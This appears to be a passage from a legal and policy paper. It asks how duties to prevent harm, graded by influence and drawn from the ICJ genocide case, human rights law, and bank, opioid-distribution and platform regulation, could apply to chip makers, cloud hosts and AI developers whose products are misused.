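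Gattini had already asked why a State that plainly neglected its duty should escape responsibility because somebody else stopped the genocide at the last moment. He cites the French lawyer Pierre-Marie Dupuy's argument that judges should assess a duty to make an effort by the effort alone. In the Court's defence, Gattini suggests that such a State would usually be responsible anyway, for conspiring or attempting to commit genocide. That would cover a State that joined the plan, but not one that ignored the warnings without wanting anybody killed, and the duty to prevent exists largely for States of the second kind.

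The Court now appears to have moved towards the critics' view. Pavlopoulos reports that the Court recognises that a state may be in breach when there is a serious risk of genocide. Myanmar would probably have lost under the old rule too, because the genocide it failed to prevent did take place. The change will therefore matter most in later cases.

If a serious risk is enough, a State that fails to act can be responsible even when the killing happens not to occur. Another State could sue while there was still time to prevent the killing, and the judges could order the defendant to start trying to prevent it. They would have to judge the danger as it looked at the time, which is harder to prove without a completed crime to confirm it, and some claims would concern crimes that never happened. Compensation would play little part, since there might be no victims.

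The change could also affect suppliers. Under a rule from 1954, the Court will not decide a case if it must first rule on the responsibility of a State that is not taking part. Germany relied on this rule against Nicaragua, because Israel is not a party to their case. If Germany's breach depended on genocide having occurred, the judges might first have to decide whether Israel had committed it. If a serious risk of genocide is enough for a breach, they might be able to judge Germany's conduct without deciding whether Israel committed genocide.

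Environmental law already contains duties that a State can breach without causing harm. In 2015 the Court held that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the environmental risks before building a road beside the San Juan River, on its border with Nicaragua. Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm.

For AI misuse, the choice between the two rules would determine when a regulator could step in. Under the 2007 rule, it could penalise a developer that sold a dangerous model without safeguards only after somebody had used the model to do harm. Under a rule based on risk, it could act as soon as the model was on sale, provided it could show that the danger was serious. Without that requirement, it might penalise companies for mostly imaginary threats.

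### Capability in the law of the sea and climate change

Courts have also adjusted the due diligence they require to a State's capability in fields where nobody intends harm. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an early account of this in a 2011 advisory opinion on deep seabed mining. A company that wants to mine there needs a sponsoring State, which must see that the company follows the rules. The judges held that this duty was an obligation of conduct. They called due diligence a "variable concept" because care that is good enough today may not be once scientists know more, and because riskier activities call for more care.

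The judges held that a sponsoring State's duties are in general the same for all States, although richer States may have to take greater precautions. They were wary of giving developing countries lighter duties because mining companies from rich countries could then set up subsidiaries there to get a less demanding sponsor. A large AI developer could avoid a graded duty in a similar way if it could move its riskiest business into a small subsidiary with little apparent influence.

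In May 2024 the same tribunal put more weight on capability in an opinion on greenhouse gases that pollute the sea. It held that a State with greater capabilities and sufficient resources must do more than a State less well placed, though the latter must still do whatever it can. The tribunal set a stringent standard for all States because the risk of serious and irreversible harm was so high.

The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. It held that States must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that the care each State owes depends partly on its capabilities and on the scientific knowledge available. A State can breach this duty by failing to regulate emissions from private companies under its jurisdiction. The Court also held that a State can be responsible even when many States contribute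 to climate change, and that an injured State can bring a claim against one of them without suing the others.

In all three fields, States have a duty of conduct that becomes more demanding as the danger grows and as the State becomes more able to act. A weak State still has to do what it can, and no State can excuse itself by pointing to others. Judges have applied these ideas to massacres, mining and emissions, so a graded duty is not limited to genocide.

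Capability means different things in different fields, though. In the climate and sea cases, it is mostly a matter of money, technology and administrative skill, and the State is usually regulating companies over which it already has legal authority. Under the genocide test, it is the State's ability to influence people who may be entirely outside its authority, so a poor neighbour may have a great deal of influence over a militia that a rich State cannot influence at all. An AI company may or may not have control over the people who use its technology. A cloud host can close a customer's account under its contract, while the developer of an open-weight model may have a large budget but no influence over the people who have downloaded it.

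## Whether influence alone can create a duty for a company

Serbia's duty to prevent genocide came from a treaty, but no such treaty binds chip makers or model developers. Anyone who wants to give these companies a duty that increases with their influence must therefore explain whether influence can create the duty or only determine its extent. Scholars of business and human rights have debated this question for two decades, mostly about factories, mines and oil fields. They use the term "leverage" for a company's ability to change the conduct of whoever is causing harm.

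### Ruggie's case against leverage

In 2000 the United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for companies, asked its members to support human rights within their "sphere of influence". It described this sphere as concentric circles, with employees in the middle, then suppliers, the marketplace, the community and, furthest out, governments. In 2003 draft UN rules used the same phrase to mark the limits of companies' legal duties, which resembled those of States. The United Nations then appointed the political scientist John Ruggie, the Compact's main drafter, to work out what the phrase meant.

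Ruggie (2008), in *Clarifying the Concepts of “Sphere of influence” and “Complicity”*, concluded that “sphere of influence” confused a company's impact with its leverage. A mine that poisons a river has an impact on the villagers downstream, and it may also have leverage over a supplier that employs children. Ruggie thought a company was always responsible for its impact, but for its leverage only in particular circumstances.

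Ruggie rejected basing a company's responsibility on its leverage, because doing so assumes that "can implies ought". His main argument was that a company would then have to answer for every harm it could help to stop, including harm it had no part in, and that nobody should have to answer for harm on that basis alone. He especially disliked the idea of requiring companies to use their influence over governments. For example, a large cloud host could perhaps make a small country take online fraud more seriously by threatening to leave, but few people would want the law to require such threats.

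The argument shows that influence alone does not create a duty for a company, but it leaves open whether influence combined with another factor can.

Ruggie also argued that basing a company's duty on its influence invites manipulation, because others can enlarge the duty by doing less themselves. A government can neglect its own work in the hope that public pressure will push a company into doing it. He concluded that the law must define the duties of States and companies independently of each other. For example, a police force might stop investigating AI fraud because model developers already ban the fraudsters they find. That risk is a good reason to keep the police force's duty the same whatever developers do, but it isn't a reason to give developers no duty.

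Ruggie also doubted that closeness was a useful measure. An internet provider that violates its customers' privacy can endanger people on the other side of the world. The Court listed distance among the things that affect a State's influence, but a regulator could learn almost nothing about an AI company's influence from distance.

He thought a company should examine conditions in the countries where it works, the effects of its own activities, and whether its relationships might contribute to abuse. He also did not want to replace influence with control or causation, because a company could then ignore abuses by suppliers it did not legally control.

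### Wood's four conditions

In *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility* (2012), the legal scholar Stepan Wood agrees that "can" does not imply "ought". A rich Canadian company with no ties to Cambodia has no duty to help Cambodian children merely because it could afford to. But Wood thinks leverage can help create a duty.

Wood starts from the duty to rescue. Someone who finds a child drowning in a pond ought to help if the risk is small, even if they did nothing to put the child there. Wood believes companies can have this duty too, but it applies only in emergencies and binds any stranger who happens to be nearby. He proposes a duty that extends beyond emergencies but binds fewer companies. A company would have to use its leverage if there was a substantial threat to human rights, it had a morally significant connection to the victim or the wrongdoer, and it could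 make an appreciable contribution at an acceptable cost.

The connection can come from a relationship, such as that between an employer and its workers, or from the company's products. If security forces use a company's products to abuse people, Wood thinks the maker has a stronger responsibility than a company that doesn't make such products. He says the same of a glue manufacturer when children sniff its glue, even if it has no dealings with the children. Of the examples in his paper, these are the closest to AI misuse.

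Much of Wood's account resembles the Court's test. The responsibility is to make a reasonable effort, not to achieve a result, and it grows with the company's leverage, the strength of its connection and the seriousness of the threat. Wood also rejects the excuse that one company's efforts would have achieved nothing. He discusses customers in a bar who watched a rape and did nothing, and argues that each should have tried to get the others to help, even if none of them could have stopped it alone.

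The argument depends on three premises:

1. A person can owe help to somebody they did not endanger.
2. A company can owe what a person can owe.
3. An existing connection justifies asking for more than a stranger would owe, and in less urgent cases.

Most people accept a moral duty to rescue others, but English and American law generally do not require people to rescue strangers. A lawmaker would need a further reason to turn Wood's moral duty into a legal one.

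Wood assumes, without arguing the point, that companies are enough like people for his purpose. The differences may even strengthen his case. He cites the philosopher Tom Sorell, who compares a company investing in a country to a permanent resident rather than a passing tourist, because it knows about local abuses in advance. Similarly, a model developer knows before it launches a product that some customers will try to misuse it.

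The premise about connections is harder to defend. People owe more to their families because of love, promises and dependence, and the sale of a chip involves little of these. The glue manufacturer seems to owe something simply because it supplied the glue. Supplying the means is a kind of contribution, even if an innocent one, so Wood's best examples may not show that leverage can create a duty where a company has contributed nothing.

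This weakness matters less for AI misuse than for Wood's general theory. If a criminal used the products of a chip maker, a cloud host, a model developer and an integrator, each company supplied something, so none of them is in the Canadian company's position. A lawmaker could limit the duty to companies whose own product or service the criminal used, or was likely to use. This limit would avoid Ruggie's main objection, because the duty would not apply to every company that could help.

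Wood admits that words such as "significant" and "substantial" are vague, and that any threshold for responsibility will be somewhat arbitrary, but argues that companies already work with equally vague standards in negligence law and environmental assessment. However, companies would need more guidance if they faced fines rather than moral criticism.

### Young on power and participation

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) wrote about sweatshops in *Responsibility and Global Justice*. The American retailer J.C. Penney alone had contracts with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Factory owners who abused their workers were plainly to blame, but they complained that competitors would undercut them if they paid more, and that the big brands demanded low prices. The companies with the most power often never dealt with the workers.

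Young keeps the ordinary idea of blame for people who commit specific wrongs. She adds that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, even if nobody can trace a particular harm to them. They can meet this responsibility only by acting together. Some owe more than others, and Young names the power to influence the system as an important reason.

On this view, taking part creates the responsibility, and power helps to determine its size. The duty to prevent genocide has a similar structure, except that a treaty creates the duty. Young left the details of how to divide responsibility to later work. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* lists the considerations she settled on as power, privilege, interest and collective ability. Privilege would increase the responsibility of a company that profits greatly from the system, even if it has little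 power to change it. The paper objects that participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of responsibility.

Young's theory fits AI misuse only in part. She wrote about harm that arises when most people follow the accepted rules, whereas a fraudster breaks them. Her account applies better to the industry's habits. If few companies check their customers, a company that starts checking may lose business to those that don't. Young notes that governments usually justify labour standards as a way to protect decent employers from being undercut, and a legal duty on AI companies would similarly protect careful companies better than voluntary promises would. However, she describes a political responsibility that carries no blame, so a regulator would need a more specific rule to fine a company for failing to meet it.

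### What the UN Guiding Principles adopted

Ruggie completed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them that June. The principles, which do not legally bind companies, describe three ways a company can be involved in harm: causing it, contributing to it, or being directly linked to it through a business relationship. Wood points out that companies in the last category have a responsibility even though they did not contribute to the harm, which is more than Ruggie had accepted in 2008.

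Suppose a company runs a photo-editing app built on another company's image model and uses the model to make fake nude pictures of real women for its advertisements. The app company causes the harm and must stop.

Now suppose the users make the pictures. If the model's developer trained a special version for the app on nude photographs, knowing that users can upload a picture of anyone, the developer contributes to the harm. It must stop contributing and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm as much as it can.

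Finally, suppose the developer sells the app company only ordinary access, forbids sexual images of real people and tests its filters, but some users get past them. The harm is then directly linked to the developer's service. The developer should use whatever leverage it has, for example by insisting that the app company block the users responsible. If it has too little leverage, it should try to gain more, perhaps by adding a right of inspection to the next contract or agreeing on common terms with other developers.

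If none of this works, the developer should consider ending the relationship. It should weigh how severe the harm is, how important the relationship is to its business, and whether leaving would itself do harm, for example because the app company might switch to an open-weight model that nobody else monitors. While the abuse continues and the developer stays, it should be able to show what it is doing about the harm, and must accept any damage to its reputation, finances or legal position.

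Whether a company contributes to a harm or is only linked to it depends partly on how much care the company has taken. According to Wood, the UN's approach treats some omissions as contributions, such as failing to assess how a business affects human rights. A developer that never asked what the app was for might therefore be contributing to the harm, even though it gave the app no special help.

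The Principles do not define a direct link. The chip maker in this example may have sold its processors to a cloud host, which rented them to the developer, which sold access to the app company. Wood argues that excluding harm two or three steps removed from a company would be too restrictive, but he also warns against including harm that is too remote.

Wood sees the category of direct links as a modest form of leverage-based responsibility. But on Wood's own account, a company that cannot make a difference, even together with others, has no duty, while under the Principles, a company without any leverage still has a responsibility to try to gain some or consider leaving. It is more accurate to say that a company must act because of the link, and that its leverage determines what it must do.

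The difference matters for a company that designs its service so that it cannot see what customers do. The company might argue that it owes nothing under Wood's conditions because it has no ability to help, but under the Principles, a company that lacks leverage has a reason to seek more.

### The OECD's guidance for AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which are recommendations from governments to companies. The Guidelines use the same three categories as the UN Principles. They add that when a company is directly linked to a harm, its responsibility to act is not meant to shift responsibility away from whoever is causing the harm. This partly answers Ruggie's worry about manipulation, at least between companies.

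On 26 January 2026, two committees of the OECD (2026) approved its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which helps companies apply the Guidelines to AI. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidance addresses three groups of companies. The first supplies what AI systems need, and includes hardware manufacturers, cloud providers and investors. The second designs, develops, deploys and monitors the systems. The third uses them, and includes companies that build AI into their own products.

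A chip maker can no longer easily say that due diligence is only for companies that build models. But the OECD guidance is voluntary, and each company identifies and ranks risks according to its own circumstances. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a response from a network of civil society groups, welcomes the approach but regrets that the final text does not identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. Without a common list, two cloud hosts with similar customers could reach different conclusions about which risks to look for.

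### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires some large companies to carry out due diligence on human rights and the environment. The Union narrowed the directive before Member States had to write it into national law, through an amendment that entered into force on 18 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. Member States now have until 26 July 2028 to pass those laws, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026). Companies must publish an annual statement for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2030.

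The original version covered European companies with more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €450 million. The thresholds are now 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. A non-EU company is covered if its turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, regardless of how many people it employs. Separate thresholds apply to franchising and licensing businesses.

A company's size is a poor measure of its influence here. A European model developer with 1,000 employees would fall outside the directive even if criminals all over the world used its model.

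For the companies it covers, the directive comes close to a graded duty. A company must take appropriate measures against harm that it has identified or should have identified. In choosing them, it must consider whether the harm is caused by the company alone, by a business partner alone, or by both jointly, and its ability to influence that partner. Where necessary, it must work with others to increase this ability.

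Under the amendment, companies no longer have to map their whole supply chain, according to Noerr's *CSDDD amending directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union*. They can begin with a general survey, using only information that is reasonably available, and look closely only where harm is most likely and most severe. This spares suppliers many questionnaires, but companies may miss dangers about which little information exists.

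If other measures fail, a company must refuse new business with the partner and suspend the relevant part of the relationship where the governing law allows it. One stated purpose of suspension is "using or increasing its leverage". Before suspending, the company must consider whether doing so would cause manifestly more harm than it prevents. If so, the company may continue the relationship. The 2024 version also required companies to end the relationship in some severe cases, but the amendment removed that requirement.

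A company that caused the harm, alone or jointly, must repair it. If only a business partner caused it, the company may choose whether to help repair it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and national law determines when victims can claim compensation.

The directive nevertheless has little bearing on AI misuse, because it mainly covers a company's own operations, subsidiaries and suppliers. On the customer side, it covers only partners that distribute, transport or store a product on the company's behalf. It excludes even these activities for export-controlled products, which can include advanced chips, once a government has authorised the export. The directive therefore does not require a chip maker to examine what buyers do with its chips.

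During the negotiations, campaigners called for wider coverage in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BHRRC calls for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology*, but the final text does not cover how customers use a product. A victim could still argue that, because a model developer keeps running its model for customers, the harm arises from the developer's own operations, which the directive does cover. The directive's definitions do not settle whether that argument is correct.

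### From States to companies

The analogy with States can still hold without a treaty. A State usually has to agree to its international duties, but a legislature can impose duties on a company without its consent. The legislature only needs a good reason, and a plausible one is that the company's product gives criminals the means to do harm. The Court's test can then help decide how much each company must do.

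The analogy between States and companies is weak on public authority. A State can make laws, search buildings and arrest people, whereas a company can refuse a request, close an account or call the police. The Court limited States to lawful means, and the same limit would restrict a company further. Privacy law, for instance, may prevent it from reading messages. Ruggie also warned that companies lack democratic legitimacy when they take on the work of governments. A developer that decides for itself which biology questions are too dangerous to answer, or which political satire is acceptable, has some of this problem. A legislature could reduce it by specifying the harms that companies must help to prevent.

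Companies also have a financial reason to do too little. A developer earns money from dangerous customers as well as harmless ones, and if it turns some away, it bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to others. The Court did not say how much expense was reasonable for a State, and a law for companies would have to be clearer. Wood's condition of acceptable cost helps, since under it a company need not ruin itself to prevent harm by others. He does not apply this limit to a company that itself causes or contributes to harm, which may have to close if it has no other way to stop the harm.

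But companies can also use a cost limit as an excuse. Sorell warns that if a company's obligations depended on its wealth, a small firm with thin profits could neglect its workers' safety without blame. An integrator could likewise claim that it cannot afford to check any of its customers. A minimum duty for every company would prevent this.

A company's greatest advantage over a State is that it can usually refuse to deal with someone. Unlike Serbia, which could not choose its neighbours, a cloud host can turn away a customer it distrusts without that customer's cooperation. But a customer whom the company wrongly suspects may get no hearing and, if the company dominates its market, may have nowhere else to go. The European directive partly addresses these risks by requiring reasonable notice before a suspension and exempting contracts that the law requires the parties to make.

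In a competitive market, one company's refusal may not prevent misuse. If a cloud host turns away a criminal, the criminal can rent the same kind of machines from another host that day, unless that host has to make the same checks.

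## What banks, drug distributors and online platforms show about graded duties

Governments already make some companies responsible for preventing wrongdoing by their customers or users. Banks must watch for money launderers, drug distributors for pharmacies that order suspicious quantities of painkillers, and large online platforms for illegal goods and content. Each duty demands more as the danger or the company's reach grows, though none comes from the Court's genocide judgment. The duties on banks and drug distributors have existed for decades.

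The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people for failing to prevent misconduct that they neither commit nor mainly profit from. Such people are gatekeepers if wrongdoers need their service. A gatekeeper duty works only if the gatekeeper can detect wrongdoing at a reasonable cost and has a reason to act, which the law may have to supply through penalties. Wrongdoers must also be unable to get the same service from somebody less careful.

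Kraakman distinguished gatekeepers, who withhold a service, from whistleblowers, who tell the authorities. A refusal takes effect at once, but a report helps only if somebody acts on it.

### Banks

In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws apply to banks, casinos, money transfer firms and many other businesses. A bank must verify a new customer's identity and understand what the account is for. The checks increase with the risk, so a bank examines a foreign politician opening a private banking account much more closely than a teacher depositing a salary.

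A bank must automatically report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. It must also file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction involves criminal money, but it does not have to identify the crime. The "reason to suspect" standard is much like the Court's rule that a State must act when it should have known of a serious risk.

FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects suspicious activity reports, received 4.8 million of them in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, along with 21.5 million cash reports, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A few large firms file many of the suspicious activity reports. Ten filers sent about 45 per cent of them in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

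Investigators plainly use the reports, but how much crime the reports prevent is harder to tell. In 88.6 per cent of the cases that US tax crime investigators opened in 2025, a bank or other business had filed at least one report on the main subject. That figure overstates how useful the reports are, because with 26 million filed a year, many people who handle a lot of cash will have one on file whether or not it helped. Only 11.7 per cent of the investigations began with a report, which is a better measure of what investigators might otherwise have missed, though a report can also help with a case that began in another way.

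FinCEN also runs a programme to recover money stolen through online fraud. In 2025 victims and their banks reported losses of $362.6 million to it. Foreign partners froze half of that, and victims got back $95.5 million. These results depend on quick reporting of the theft, so they are weak evidence of how well banks spot criminals themselves. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of the criminal money that passed through the financial system. The estimate is old and rough, and it leaves out any crime that banks' checks deterred.

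Compliance costs small banks proportionally more than large ones. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office looked at 11 banks and found that compliance took about 2 per cent of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1 per cent at the three largest.

Banks have good reason to report too much suspicious activity. A bank risks a fine if it fails to file a report, but an unnecessary report costs it little, and the customer cannot sue over it. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in 2025, almost all of it on TD Bank.

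Many American states allow cannabis businesses, for example, but federal law did not in 2025, so banks had to file reports on them even when nothing else looked wrong. According to the Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025), roughly 80 per cent of the reports on cannabis businesses are of this routine kind. Investigators learn little from them except that a cannabis business has a bank account.

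Another 13 per cent of the cannabis reports recorded that a bank had ended its relationship with a customer. Banks sometimes drop a whole class of customers because that is cheaper than examining each one, a practice known as de-risking. The cannabis figures are weak evidence of it, because they do not separate customers dropped for suspicious behaviour from those dropped only for being in the cannabis business. In 2024, 816 banks and 182 credit unions were still filing reports on cannabis businesses, so the industry as a whole still had access to banking.

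### Opioid distributors

American law requires addictive medicines to move through a closed chain in which manufacturers sell to distributors, distributors ship to pharmacies, and pharmacies dispense to patients with a prescription. Every company in the chain must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and keep effective controls against diversion, the transfer of legal drugs to illegal use. Of the three regimes, this one most resembles the AI supply chain, because several companies handle the product in turn and each has its own duty.

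A distributor must check a pharmacy before accepting it as a customer, and then check each order. An order is suspicious if it is unusually large or frequent, or departs substantially from the pharmacy's normal pattern. The distributor must report a suspicious order to the DEA and may ship it only if further inquiries show that diversion is unlikely.

The record in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (Keenan, 2025), a federal appeal ruling, shows how badly graded duties could fail. The case concerns Huntington and the surrounding Cabell County, where 1,002 people died of opioid overdoses between 2001 and 2018. The defendants are the drug distributors AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson, which have 90 per cent of the national market.

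Each distributor set its own monthly limit for each pharmacy and looked more closely only at orders that reached that limit. The DEA did not prescribe a formula. AmerisourceBergen set the limit at three times a pharmacy's average monthly order over the previous four months. A formula like this catches a sudden jump but misses steady growth, because the limit rises with the pharmacy's orders. A pharmacy that averaged 10,000 pills a month could order almost 30,000 before anyone held the order. If it then ordered 25,000 a month for four months, its limit would rise to 75,000.

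The distributors also raised the limits, often just as a pharmacy was about to reach one. An AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies to ask for an increase so that the company would not have to report their orders. Some McKesson employees called its increases "almost automatic". Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders above the limit from one Cabell County pharmacy and reported 16 of them. Some of the other 759 may have had an innocent explanation, but a company is a poor judge of that when it sets its own limits and profits from orders it doesn't report.

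A supplier may be able to find out much more than it sees in its ordinary business. The distributors said they saw only bulk orders, not prescriptions, but they did not dispute an expert's testimony that they had access to data that would have identified the doctors who prescribed most. In some years, 1 per cent of the county's prescribers accounted for more than 40 per cent of its opioid pills. One pharmacy emailed AmerisourceBergen a list of frequent prescribers that included two doctors who later lost their licences.

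In 2018 Congress gave drug manufacturers and distributors access to anonymised data on other companies' shipments. Under the same law, each company still had to identify, stop and report suspicious orders, as the West Virginia Judiciary (2022) noted in a ruling on distributors' duties. The data can help reveal when a pharmacy has split a large order among several distributors, each of which sees only an ordinary one. An AI user can similarly split a harmful task among several models.

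### The opioid cases in court

In 2021 the three distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion in a national settlement, and the manufacturer Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $5 billion. The distributors also agreed to set up a clearing house to pool data on where the drugs go. Because these were settlements, no court decided how much of the harm each company had caused.

Some local governments went to trial instead, and they have done much worse. Most relied on public nuisance, an old area of law that covers unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. Baltimore won $266 million from McKesson and AmerisourceBergen in 2024, but the trial court later cut the award to $152 million. In April 2026 Maryland's highest court threw out the rest, according to Insurance Journal's *Maryland Top Court Nixes Baltimore’s $152 Million Opioid Public Nuisance Verdict* (2026). The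 city keeps about $400 million from settlements with other companies.

The court was applying a decision it had made a month earlier in a case against pharmacies and the firms that manage drug benefits for insurers. In *Express Scripts, Inc., et al. v. Anne Arundel County, Maryland*, Justice Booth (2026) held for the majority that licensed dispensing of opioids is not a public nuisance. State and federal law already regulated every stage of the supply chain in detail, and the court thought it should leave complex social problems to the legislature. The Baltimore Banner reported that the court also refused to recognise a public right to be free from the effects of other people misusing a lawful product. A Maryland city that sued a model developer for public nuisance over misuse by the developer's customers would probably face the same objection.

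Huntington and Cabell County at first did better on appeal. The trial judge, David Faber, had held in 2022 that distributors only had to avoid pharmacies that were in effect part of the illegal market. In October 2025 the appeal judges rejected this reading because much of the damage is done by the time a pharmacy reaches that point. They sent the case back to Faber and told him to consider whether the distributors could have foreseen what doctors, pharmacies and drug dealers would do. Under West Virginia law, a later party's wrongdoing does not excuse an earlier careless party who could reasonably have foreseen it.

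In November 2026 Faber ruled for the distributors again. He found that most doctors had prescribed in good faith, following the medical standards of the time, and that the distributors had not acted unreasonably in filling the resulting bulk orders (Jenkins, 2026, *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*). The city and county, which had asked for about $2.5 billion for treatment and prevention, plan to appeal.

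The two courts disagree about public nuisance, but neither doubts that regulators can require distributors to stop suspicious orders. A legislator who wants AI companies to pay for misuse they fail to prevent should write that liability into the statute, because courts may not impose it under general law.

Faber's finding also shows a weakness in any duty that depends on spotting unusual activity. When doctors everywhere prescribe more, large orders become normal, and a distributor that compares each pharmacy's orders with its past orders or with those of nearby pharmacies finds little to report.

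### Online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act sorts online services into tiers and adds duties at each tier. An internet access provider, in the lowest tier, must provide little more than a contact point, clear terms and a yearly report on the content it restricts. A company that stores content for users must also let people report illegal material, and must alert the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A platform that spreads users' content to the public must let them contest its decisions, and a marketplace must check who its traders are. Small firms are mostly exempt from the platform rules.

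The top tier of platforms begins at 45 million monthly users in the European Union, about a tenth of its population. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* describes their main duty as assessing the risks their services create and taking proportionate measures against them. They must also pay for independent audits. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users post. In the lower tiers, a company's duty to deal with illegal content therefore usually begins when somebody reports it, and a company that doesn't look for such content has less to do. The largest platforms must look for risks, so they cannot rely on ignorance.

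The European Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million. X had broken transparency rules, partly because its paid blue checkmarks exposed users to impersonation scams, according to Pingen (2026) in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The Commission then fined two online marketplaces, Temu €200 million in May 2026 and AliExpress €550 million in July. The AliExpress fine was the largest up to then, according to Jahangir (2026) in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*.

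Temu had assessed its risks, but badly. PPC Land (2026) reported that the Commission had an independent organisation buy and test goods from the site. Many of the chargers failed basic electrical safety tests, and The Next Web's *Brussels fines Temu €200M under the DSA for unsafe baby toys* adds that a meaningful share of the baby toys posed medium to high safety risks. Such testing is a good answer to the worry that companies will meet a duty of conduct with paperwork alone. The regulator compared the company's account of its risks with what a customer could buy, and did not have to prove that a toy had injured a child.

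However, the investigation took about a year and a half and concerned a risk assessment from 2024. A model developer may release several new models in that time. When setting AliExpress's fine, the Commission also counted the newness of the law in the company's favor, according to Lewis Silkin (2026).

It is too early to say whether the fines have made the platforms safer. AliExpress had until 20 October 2026 to submit a plan for fixing its failings, and the Commission's decision on the plan is due around 20 December. X has appealed against its fine, and AliExpress reportedly intends to. The fines are also little evidence about over-blocking, where a company removes lawful material because it fears a penalty, since none of the three punished a platform for removing too much.

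### How the regimes meet Kraakman's conditions

| Condition | Banks | Opioid distributors | Largest platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can detect wrongdoing cheaply | Partly. They see payments, but often not what the payments are for | Mostly. Unusual orders stand out, but general overprescribing does not | Partly. They can read every listing, but may have to test the goods |
| Has reason to act | Yes, and enough to cause over-reporting | Too little in the years the West Virginia case covers | Growing, with the first fines |
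| Wrongdoers cannot go elsewhere | Partly. Cash and foreign firms remain | Mostly, within the legal supply | No. Sellers can move to smaller sites |

Of the three industries, drug distributors were best placed to detect misuse and their customers had the fewest alternatives, yet their regime failed most conspicuously. Three firms with nine-tenths of the market could have stopped a great many pills, but they earned money on every order and set their own limits. Chip design is about as concentrated, so market share alone is not enough reason to expect a chip maker to use its position to prevent misuse.

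Banks also reported too many payments, while distributors refused too few orders. A bank can usually report a suspicious payment and still let it go through, so it loses almost nothing by reporting. A distributor that finds an order suspicious may lose the sale. Two industries are too few to prove a rule, but AI companies would probably report too many customers if they had a duty to report, and refuse too few if they had a duty to refuse and no regulator checked.

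An information-sharing scheme helps only if companies use it. More than 7,200 American financial institutions have registered to exchange suspicions about customers with one another, but only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million reports in 2025, or 1.4 per cent, mentioned such an exchange.

The United States can take the stronger step of cutting foreign wrongdoers off from its financial system. FinCEN did this in October 2025 to the Cambodian company Huione Group, which it considered a money laundering concern. The measure works because foreign firms need access to American banks. A government could do something similar to a careless cloud host abroad only if the host depended on something the government controlled, such as the supply of new chips.

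The three regimes also grade their duties differently. Banks must do more when customers are riskier, distributors when orders are more unusual, and platforms when they pass a certain size. The number of users is the easiest of these measures to check, and it reflects a company's influence better than the turnover thresholds in the European due diligence directive. But a small website that sells only stolen bank details would stay out of the top tier, even though its owner could stop those sales by closing the site.

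## How to measure each actor's influence

To set a company's duty in proportion to its influence, a regulator has to estimate how much misuse the company could prevent, and how much prevention would burden the company and everyone else.

### The parts of influence

To prevent an attempt at misuse, a company has to notice it and be able to stop it, and the user must not then succeed through another supplier. As a formula:

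share of attempts prevented = chance of noticing × chance of stopping what it notices × chance that the user does not succeed elsewhere

Suppose a cloud host notices 20 per cent of attempts and can always close the account, but half of the users it expels carry on with another host. It prevents 10 per cent of attempts (0.20 × 1 × 0.50). Because the three factors multiply, a company has very little influence if any one of them is very low. A dominant chip maker may be hard to replace, but it prevents almost no misuse if it never learns what customers do with its chips. The developer of an open-weight model may read about misuse in a newspaper but have no way to stop it.

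Prevention also costs a company money, through spending on staff and computing and through the sales it refuses. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue in *Foundations For Platform Liability* that lawmakers have relied on an idea of this cost to online platforms that is now outdated, partly because automated monitoring has made it feasible to catch bad actors.

Lawful users are also harmed when a company mistakes them for criminals. Suppose 100 of a service's million users are trying to misuse it. A filter that catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else will flag 9,999 innocent people, about 167 for each criminal it catches. That may be tolerable if flagged users only have to rephrase a question, but not if the company closes their accounts. Spier and Van Loo think that fear of driving away lawful activity should affect how strict the liability is and how much a company pays,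 but should not rule liability out. A graded duty could similarly require mild measures on weak suspicion and reserve account closures for strong evidence.

### The least-cost avoider

The least-cost avoider rule, which economists use to decide who should pay for an accident, comes from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). It makes the party with the cheapest precaution pay for the accident. That party will then take the precaution whenever it costs less than the harm, and nobody else will waste money duplicating it. In 1972 Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed a version that requires less of judges. The court decides which party was in the best position to judge which precautions were worthwhile and act on that judgment, and makes that party pay, without having to evaluate the precautions itself.

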